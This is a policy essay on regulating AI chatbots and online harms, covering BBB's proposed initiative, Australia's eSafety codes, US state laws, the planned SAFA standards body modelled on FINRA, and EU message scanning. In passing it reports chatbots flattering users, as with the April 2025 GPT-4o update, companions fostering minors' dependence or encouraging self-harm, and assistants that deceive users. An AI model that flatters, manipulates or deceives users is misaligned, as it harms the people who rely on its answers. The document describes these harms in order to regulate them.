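Mary Engle, who leads policy at BBB National Programs, argued for a chatbot scheme in *AI Chatbot Companions*. She wrote that leading AI companies could set clear standards together and prove they were following them, without waiting for legislators. She thought companies' own parental controls were not enough, partly because children can evade them, open new accounts or switch apps. Her plan shares the last of these weaknesses, since a teenager could switch to an app whose maker never signed up.

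The initiative belongs to BBB National Programs' foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation. In the first of two phases, participants would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use. They would list the harms, set standards for chatbot behaviour and design tests to measure how common each harm is. In the second phase, the centre would publish the safeguards and ask companies to adopt them. It would also set up an outside body to hold those companies to account.

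The tests could be the most useful part. If every company ran the same test each year, outsiders could see whether harm was falling and which products were worst. The centre also wants psychologists, safety experts and advocacy groups to help write the safeguards alongside AI companies, so some of the people writing them would have no commercial interest in selling subscriptions. Businesses that use chatbots in games, streaming services and consumer brands would also take part.

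In May 2026, however, both phases were still proposals. Engle and colleagues described the kinds of participant but named no AI company. There were no finished safeguards to adopt and no body to hear complaints. BBB National Programs' children's advertising unit already had guidance, a "risk matrix" that helps companies spot dangers when they use generative AI in products for children. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* lists compulsive use, misplaced trust and unhealthy emotional attachment among the risks to address. Sycophancy can contribute to all three, but the list does not name it, and the initiative does not cover adults.

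### Drafts that the Australian regulator turned down

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, trade associations draft codes for their part of the online industry. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, registers a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it does not, she can write a binding standard herself.

In July 2024 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked five associations to draft codes to protect children from pornography, serious violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The associations asked for more time and submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April she told them none was good enough to register, according to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. They sent revised versions in May.

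Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered three of the draft codes in June, covering search engines, hosting companies and internet providers, and sent the rest back again. One of her main objections was that the rules on companion chatbots did not cover those inside social networks and messaging services. School nurses had told her office of children as young as 10 who spent up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations. Her office warned that she would start writing mandatory standards if the next drafts fell short.

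The associations knew that she might refuse their drafts and write standards instead. She had done so in an earlier round of codes, on illegal material, after refusing two drafts in 2023. Her standard for messaging, gaming and dating services applies "to the exclusion of any industry code" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). This time the associations added the chatbot rules, and she registered the remaining six codes on 9 September 2025.

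In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Inman Grant called the result proof that co-regulation can work. Because the industry wrote the codes, she argued, the public could be confident that companies considered the measures feasible. This is an advantage, since a company can hardly call its own trade association's rule impossible. But the industry's first draft had left out AI companions on the services where many teenagers spend their time. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the regulator's power to replace that draft, and BBB National Programs has no comparable power over an AI company that offers a weak safeguard.

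Australia's process took 20 months, from the commissioner's request to the start of the last codes in March 2026. That was about ten times as long as it took to arrange the White House commitments of 2023.

### What the codes require

The codes define a companion chatbot as one that uses machine learning to let people produce material, simulates a personal relationship through human-like conversation, and carries a real risk of generating restricted material. A company can therefore keep its chatbot outside the definition by making that risk negligible. The restricted categories are pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, graphic violence and instructions for violence.

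A company rates the risk that Australian children will use its chatbot to generate each kind of material. The table lists the duties that follow from each rating under eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2025).

| Risk | Main duty |
|---|---|
| High | Check users' ages before they can use the chatbot or generate the material |
| Moderate | Check users' ages, or block the material, test the model regularly and fix any faults |
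| Low | None of the measures written specifically for companion chatbots |

A romantic companion app might rate its risk as high for sexual material and low for instructions for violence, so it would have to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations. Asking users to type in a date of birth is not enough. Acceptable methods include photo identification, credit-card checks and software that estimates age from a face, according to eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025).

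A company that rates its own risk has an incentive to choose "low". The codes limit this by requiring a written method and record, which the regulator can ask to see. A high-risk company must also study ways to limit the danger before it makes a change likely to greatly increase children's exposure to restricted material. A similar duty covering sycophancy might have made OpenAI test its April 2025 update for it, but the Australian duty would not have, because flattery is not a restricted category.

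The codes distinguish companions from "productivity-focused assistants", which complete tasks and provide facts. General assistants can fall under a separate code for websites and apps, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers "high impact" generative AI services. The distinction matters because most children use assistants. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. eSafety considers the distinction to be becoming less clear.

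### Enforcement and its effects

If a company breaks a code, the regulator can order it to comply. If the company disobeys that order, a court can impose the largest penalty, up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety (2026) issued the first order under the new codes in May 2026, to a "nudify", or undressing, service based in Argentina that attracted nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The regulator gave the company, which had ignored its earlier messages, 14 days to protect children. After that, it could seek a penalty or tell search engines to stop listing the site. Delisting is useful against a foreign company that might never pay an Australian fine.

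eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists two further actions under the same codes. One, in June, concerned age checks on a service that generates restricted material. The other, in November, was against a company that had failed to assess its risks or explain its risk rating when the regulator asked. That case shows that companies cannot simply rate themselves and keep the reasoning private. The regulator withheld the names of the services and did not identify any of them as a companion chatbot.

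Companion apps had already changed under a different legal power. In October 2025 the regulator ordered four of them to explain how they protected children. They faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they failed to answer, according to eSafety. The answers, published in March 2026, showed that none had meaningful age checks. Three of the four did not direct users to crisis support when a conversation turned to self-harm, and two had no safety staff.

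| App | Crisis support for self-harm | What the company did after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Not among the three that failed to offer it | Added age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | None | Ended free chat and required a subscription |
| Chub AI | None | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | None | Promised further age checks |

Most voluntary AI pledges have produced nothing as concrete, but Australia was not responsible for all of these changes. Character.AI had already restricted minors' conversations amid American lawsuits, and Nomi had only made a promise. The changes also do not show how many children encountered less harmful material. A teenager in Australia who wants Chub AI may get around the block or choose a smaller app that the regulator has not yet noticed.

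Some services responded by leaving Australia, so adults lost access to them too. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the codes do not stop adults from viewing legal material, but the owner of Pornhub blocked all Australian users instead of checking their ages, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. An AI company that found a sycophancy rule too expensive could also leave a small market.

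The codes also restrict only particular kinds of material, so a companion chatbot could follow them perfectly while persuading a lonely 14-year-old that she needed no other friends. In October 2026 Australia's House of Representatives tried to close this gap in a bill on a "digital duty of care". It added chatbot conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November, as Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports. The industry-drafted codes had been fully in force for less than nine months by then.

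### American state laws and a bargain in California

American states have moved faster than the BBB initiative. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to software, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has similar rules on suicide. Protzmann, in *AI Chatbot Companions*, describes newer laws that go further. From January 2027, Washington and Connecticut will restrict tactics that make minors emotionally dependent, such as feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave or using "excessive praise" to prolong a conversation. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon limit rewards or affirmation designed to maximise engagement.

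Enforcement varies by state. Oregon lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while Georgia can fine a company up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills and warned that a patchwork of laws would be hard for companies to follow. She preferred industry standards, parental controls and narrow safeguards. But a patchwork can also encourage a common standard, because one product that satisfies the strictest states may be cheaper to run than a different version for each state.

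Companies have tried to shape these laws as well as comply with them. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption helps a company more than a weak voluntary code does, because the company can then truthfully say that it obeys the law.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, merged the ballot measures on children and AI that each had proposed in California. The joint measure would have made companies estimate users' ages, give minors stronger protection and submit to independent safety audits. California lets sponsors withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it if legislators pass a bill they like. That gives a company and one advocacy group unusual influence over a law that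 will apply to everyone else.

The two sponsors' deal did not bind any company. SB 1119, one of the California bills that followed, would extend the state's rules on emotional dependence, but it was still a proposal when Protzmann surveyed the field. Companies' duties in California in 2026 came from SB 243, which the governor had signed before the deal.

Common Sense Media criticised OpenAI despite their partnership. In October 2026 it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026). An advocacy group is a useful member of a pact if it can help write a rule and still publish harsh test results, provided it does not depend on the companies for money.

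### Character.AI's promises after its bankruptcy

Voluntary safeguards can also disappear when a company changes hands. Character.AI, whose maker had received the letter on sycophancy from the attorneys general, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. Disney offered $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that another bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users for consent again.

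TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) that the attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), says that the service will continue and that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The exception will protect only children whom Character.AI has identified as under 18, so if a 15-year-old passed as an adult by giving a false age, her conversations would go to the buyer.

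Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale would break the seller's privacy policy, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale before approving it. No similar rule protects a promise about how a chatbot will behave. A company that bought Character.AI out of bankruptcy could decide that its limits on minors were bad for business and relax them wherever the law allowed.

A company that buys a chatbot service will have to follow California's suicide-prevention rules and Australia's codes, because these apply to whoever runs the service. For example, three nudify services withdrew from Australia in late 2025 after the regulator acted, then returned under a new owner with mandatory age checks. A voluntary pact could try to bind new owners too by requiring members to sell only to buyers who agree to join. That clause might work in an ordinary sale, but a bankrupt company can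 often escape contracts that would reduce what its creditors receive.

### Whether any of these rules reaches flattery of adults

Four invented replies show how far the rules extend. The American column uses the Washington and Connecticut laws, which come closest to regulating sycophancy.

| Reply | Australia's codes | Washington and Connecticut from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A companion encourages a 15-year-old to harm herself | Covered | Covered |
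| A companion makes a 15-year-old feel guilty for logging off | Not covered | Covered |
| An assistant accepts a 15-year-old's wrong homework answer to please him | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the praise is excessive and meant to keep him talking |
| An assistant praises a 45-year-old's hopeless business plan | Not covered | Not covered by the limits on praise, which protect minors |

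Some state rules benefit adults. Washington requires reminders to users of all ages that a chatbot is not human, and procedures for suicidal users can save adults too. But a reminder every three hours does not help a man who puts his savings into a business plan on a chatbot's advice. BBB National Programs' draft would not help him either, because it is for children and teenagers.

Legislators have reasons to start with children. Voters of both parties support protecting them, and adults can more reasonably object when a government decides how a chatbot may speak to them. American laws must also comply with the First Amendment's free speech protections, and Engle and colleagues warned that court rulings on social media laws "do not bode well" for chatbot laws. A ban on flattering adults would probably be harder to defend than a limit on manipulating minors.

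A voluntary pact would avoid much of this difficulty because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private agreements. Companies could promise that their assistants would stick to correct answers when adults object, and a state could punish a broken promise as deception without banning the praise.

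## An industry-run regulator: FINRA and the planned AI standards authority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It can fine them, which the panels that settle American advertising disputes cannot do, and it can also make them repay customers and bar them from the business. In 2026 Google proposed a similar body for the makers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version without the government supervision that FINRA has.

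### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit, but a brokerage firm generally has to join it to do business with the American public. X, by contrast, could leave GIFCT and keep operating as before. FINRA's more than 3,000 members pay fees that support a budget of $1.3 billion, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). That is almost as much as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

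FINRA writes detailed rules for its members, and the SEC has final authority over them. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

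Some of FINRA's rules deal with a conflict of interest much like the one behind sycophancy. A broker who earns commissions makes more money when customers trade more, just as an AI company may make more when users keep talking. Suppose a customer keeps $50,000 with a broker and pays $12,000 in commissions and other trading costs in a year. Those costs are 24% of the account, so the investments must gain 24% before the customer makes any money. Regulators generally take a figure above 20% as a sign of excessive trading, but they have no comparable threshold for sycophancy.

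FINRA's staff examine members' records and investigate suspected violations. Penalties include fines, restitution (repaying customers), suspension and permanent bars. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's power to expel a firm is under challenge. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision (Frazier, 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*).

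Customers can also bring their own claims to FINRA's arbitration service, and the broker has to take part. One arbitrator usually decides a claim of up to $50,000 from written documents, while three normally hear a claim above $100,000. The decision is binding, and FINRA can suspend a firm that does not pay within 30 days. Arbitration is cheaper than a lawsuit, but most brokers' contracts require it, so customers often have little choice. Suspension does little for a customer whose broker has already gone out of business.

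### FINRA's record for customers

Two cases against the trading app Robinhood show the sums involved. In June 2021 FINRA ordered it to pay a record $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution over failures that included misleading information and service outages. In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood companies a total of $26 million and ordered one of them to pay customers $3.75 million. The companies settled both cases without admitting or denying the findings. Across the two cases, FINRA imposed about $5 in fines for every $1 that went to customers. Critics see a conflict of interest in letting FINRA spend the fines it collects.

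Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports him saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Robinhood's 2025 payments came to about 1% of its 2024 revenue of nearly $3 billion. But the two Robinhood cases mostly concerned different conduct, so they don't show that the company treated the first fine as a cost of doing business.

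Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. FINRA's early record with one of its newer powers gives her accusation some support. FINRA can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

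An older scandal involved FINRA's predecessor, which ran the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers in many large stocks almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost $250 to a 25-cent gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on the governing board. As Thomas points out, the SEC has compared this form of regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of industry control. The SEC could also correct the dealers' regulator when it failed, whereas an industry body without a supervisor would have nobody to correct it.

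### From Google's proposal to a plan without the government

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Google took up the idea on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Its white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026), calls for a frontier AI regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Each year, outside auditors would check at first whether a company had followed its own safety framework, and later whether it met common standards. They would send their final reports to the new body in confidence, so users would not see them.

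Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own plan for an AI standards body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis hoped to have it working "before year-end".

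The Trump administration was considering a similar body. Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal to create one under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. A draft executive order then did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went further, as 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

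Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

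On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

SAFA does not appear to have launched by 5 December 2026. In late September its working group was still discussing who might lead it, and had not approached some of the candidates on its list. That month the three companies signed a Joint Commitment with the White House that requires them to hire outside auditors by 31 December. SAFA is meant to set the qualifications for such auditors, but the first ones will probably start work before it has done so.

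### What SAFA would lack

The table compares FINRA with SAFA as press reports described it in September. The companies had not published a charter, so some of the gaps may close.

| | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers who deal with the public | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
| Supervisor | The SEC, which approves rules and hears appeals | None |
| Checks on members | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and auditors; SAFA may also run tests |
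| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Redress for customers | Restitution and arbitration | None reported |

The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Hong Kong news report. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to join the first round of evaluations. SAFA would therefore face the free-rider problem, which FINRA avoids because its members' competitors must follow the same rules.

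A private body can punish its members without a statute. SAFA's founders could agree by contract to pay fines, as shops do under the card networks' rules. But a shop that stops accepting Visa loses customers, whereas an AI company that left SAFA would lose only its certificate, unless business customers or insurers required one.

Nobody would be responsible for stepping in if SAFA wrote weak rules or ignored violations. American securities self-regulation has had a government backstop since Congress set it up in the 1930s, when an SEC chairman wanted the government to keep its shotgun "behind the door", ready but preferably unused. Frazier describes how the exchanges' failures led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, to the point that the agency was closely involved in everyday rules.

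SAFA's lack of a route to compensation would matter most to users of AI assistants. A broker's customer can bring a $20,000 claim to arbitration without hiring a lawyer. Someone who lost $20,000 on a business that an assistant had praised for weeks could complain to the assistant's maker, but would probably have to sue to get any money back. SAFA could set up an arbitration service, but it would first need a rule for when flattery entitles a user to payment.

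### Whether consumer harms are in scope

The reports on SAFA list four tasks: supporting outside testing before release, standardising how companies report safety and security incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and setting qualifications for auditors. The reports do not mention sycophancy, emotional dependence or bad advice. Incident reporting could still extend to consumer harms if SAFA defined an incident broadly enough, rather than limiting it to cyberattacks and escaped models. OpenAI would then have had to report the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users.

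The earlier proposals suggest the narrow definition is more likely. Google wants the new regulator to focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its paper, Google treats chatbots as a separate consumer issue that existing laws can handle with some changes, but it recommends federal rules to protect children from chatbots that claim to be human, promote emotional dependency or use game-like rewards to keep them engaged. These recommendations could help a 14-year-old with a companion app, but they do not mention sycophancy and would do little for adults.

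Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that this division favours harms that are dramatic and easy to picture. He points out that existing law usually depends on identifying a particular act and an injured person, while dependency builds up gradually. The need for different expertise does not explain why only one kind of harm should get a new regulator with its own auditors. Google can reply that a body expert in biological weapons has no special knowledge of loneliness, but that is a good reason only for using different staff.

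Hassabis proposes testing models for signs of deception, which is closer to sycophancy. A test might catch an assistant that can identify a wrong sum but still tells the user it is right. But his plan exempts models below the frontier, and a companion app built on an older, cheaper model can still flatter its users.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined, already shares safety information among AI companies. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into AI systems, and AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum lists five workstreams, none of which is about consumer harms: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and companies' frontier safety frameworks.

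The Frontier Model Forum's stated purpose is broad enough to include them. According to *Our mission*, the forum aims to share information about "frontier AI safety" among governments, universities, civil society and industry. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update, so other companies did not need the forum to learn from it. A confidential exchange would be more useful for near misses that companies catch before release and never publish.

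### Experts, licences and barriers to small firms

Supporters of a self-regulatory body think a normal government agency could not keep up. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress is unlikely to allow that salary for a civil servant, but an industry-funded body could pay it. Such a body could also update a test as soon as a new model made it useless. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Most of this support was for a body under federal supervision, so the supporters did not necessarily want SAFA in its September form.

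Amodei preferred an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The AI agency could block dangerous models from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Amodei's company now belongs to the group planning SAFA, which he may regard as a first step because the administration has resisted any licensing agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, and SAFA has not published such a roadmap.

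Industry funding worries people who otherwise like the FINRA model. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe". They also want to reserve seats for public-interest groups, because people will not trust a body that ignores their concerns.

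Smaller companies fear that the leading companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Developers of open models face a further difficulty because they cannot recall or correct a model once people have downloaded it. Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models fall below the threshold.

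This answer works for rules on biological weapons, since few companies can build a model dangerous enough to need such rules, but it would not work for rules on sycophancy, which would have to cover small companion apps. If a full evaluation cost $500,000, Google could easily afford it, but it could put an app with $1 million in revenue out of business. A consumer body would need a cheaper test for small firms, much as the payment card industry lets small shops fill in a questionnaire instead of hiring an assessor.

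### Rivals agreeing on standards

American antitrust law limits what SAFA's members could agree to, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its supposed benefits, but they usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against the harm to competition, so rivals can normally agree on how to test a product.

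An industry agreement can violate antitrust law even when its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Ten years later the court heard a case against steel companies that had packed a private safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. It held that antitrust law applied to the companies even though governments routinely adopted the association's code. Gomez's complaint raises a similar concern, that three large companies could choose tests that suit their own models.

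The antitrust risk depends on what the members promise. A shared sycophancy test would be fairly easy to defend if each company were free to decide what to do about its score. A joint promise to delay new models, or to drop a popular feature such as memory, would be harder to defend because it would take away a choice that customers might want. A 2004 federal law gives some protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, including relief from triple damages if they notify the authorities, but it does not extend that protection to the companies that take part.

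FINRA avoids much of this trouble because Congress created the system by statute and the SEC supervises it. Thomas wants Congress to create a similar exception for AI safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law that can shield cooperating companies from antitrust claims. SAFA gave up the government role that would have made either route straightforward. Its founders could lower the legal risk themselves by letting rivals such as Cohere vote on the standards and letting any company release a model that fails them. However, SAFA could not then keep a bad model off the market.

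## How pacts work across borders

FINRA, its members and most of their customers are in one country, so one set of courts can enforce its rules. Online harm often involves several countries. Suppose a man in Canada pretends to be a teenager and persuades a 13-year-old girl in Portugal to send him sexual pictures. They use an American company's app, which stores its messages in Ireland. The Portuguese police can't arrest him in Canada or search the company's computers. They have to ask foreign authorities for help, which often takes months, and he may contact other children in the meantime.

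Regulators also have difficulty enforcing rules across borders. In April 2024, after a teenager stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove copies of the video. X hid them from users in Australia but left them up elsewhere. When the commissioner asked the Federal Court to make X hide them worldwide, the judge refused. He thought other countries would probably ignore an Australian order about what their own residents could watch.

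### Three ways around the problem

One way to apply a pact across borders is by contract. Visa's rules reach shops in Portugal and Canada through their banks' contracts, and AI companies could likewise promise each other to follow a pact in every country where they operate. They could also agree to settle disputes by private arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention that commits their courts to enforcing foreign arbitration awards, so a penalty under a pact might be easier to collect abroad than a regulator's fine. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy.

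A company can also apply one set of terms of service to all its users. If the man in Canada breaks them, the app's owner can close his account within minutes without asking a court in any country. Most data-sharing pacts, including the Global Signal Exchange, rely on members to act under their own rules. But closing his account doesn't stop him from opening another one elsewhere.

To stop an offender for good, the company has to pass what it knows to a police force that can arrest him. Child protection has the most developed system for this. American law requires companies to report child-abuse material, and they do so through the CyberTipline, which NCMEC, the American clearing house, created in 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC makes the reports available to police in the countries concerned. More than 1,900 companies now report to NCMEC, and 84% of the reports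 are connected to abuse outside the United States, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*. Because so many people abroad use American apps, the American reporting duty gives foreign police many of their leads.

Sharing scam data across borders is not yet well established. In 2024, Google asked governments to promote it (Erickson, 2024, *A safer internet*). The Wilson Center reports that in March 2026 Interpol announced Operation Shadow Storm, a British-funded task force that will pool intelligence from 196 countries on scam compounds. Interpol cannot make arrests, so national police will still have to carry out the raids.

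National law also determines what the police can do with a report. Germany's federal police, the BKA, receive more than 500 tips a day from the United States, but only slightly more than half concern a crime under German law, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. A member of parliament quoted in the article calls the rest false reports, though some may be correct reports of material that broke a company's rules but not German law.

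### The EU's exemption for scanning private messages

Companies can report abuse in private messages only if they look for it, and European privacy law restricts that. The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, forbids companies from monitoring messages without the users' consent. It did not originally cover messaging apps or web-based email, and some companies that ran these services voluntarily scanned them for child-abuse material. A new definition brought these services under the directive on 21 December 2020, according to the preamble to *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). Companies then needed an exemption to continue scanning, but the EU did not have one ready.

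Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan but did not require them to. It was supposed to last three years while legislators agreed on a permanent law. They didn't agree in time, so they extended it to 3 April 2026.

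They missed that deadline too. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for two more years. The European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. Talks between the Parliament and national governments failed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports, and the exemption expired.

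It was unclear what the law now allowed. Lawyers at Freshfields wrote that companies had lost their legal cover for detecting and reporting abuse in messages. The Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) said that scanning was not explicitly prohibited but that companies faced significant uncertainty. *‘Irresponsible failure’*, a news report that the foundation reproduced, called scanning illegal and noted that companies still had to remove illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

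Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced in Google's *Reaffirming commitment to child safety* that they would carry on. Meister reports that they relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. It is doubtful that terms of service satisfy a law that requires users' consent, because few people read them, and somebody who emails a Gmail user from another service may never have accepted Google's.

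By June, the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month. The number had dropped slightly, but the BKA could find no concrete link to the end of the exemption. It had predicted a drastic fall. The director of Europol, the EU's police agency, had also expressed grave concern about losing leads, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

| | First gap | Second gap |
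|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2020 to August 2021 | 3 April to 31 July 2026 |
| What large companies did | Facebook stopped scanning, while Google and Microsoft continued | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue |
| Reports | Fell by about 58% across the EU | Fell slightly in Germany, where the number often fluctuates |

Facebook's policy change probably explains much of the difference. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), Facebook's owner, Meta, found 3.6 million abusive items involving EU users in 2023, while the four other companies that reported under the exemption found about 18,000 items and cases between them. When one company supplies nearly all of a voluntary scheme's results, that company's lawyers can halt most of the scheme by themselves.

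The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to the exemption. Files in NCMEC's reports about the EU fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, even though companies were free to scan. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which may explain some of the fall because encryption prevents the company from reading them. Grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 to 106,069 over the same period. Part of that rise in the European figures may come from a US law of May 2024 that required companies to report grooming.

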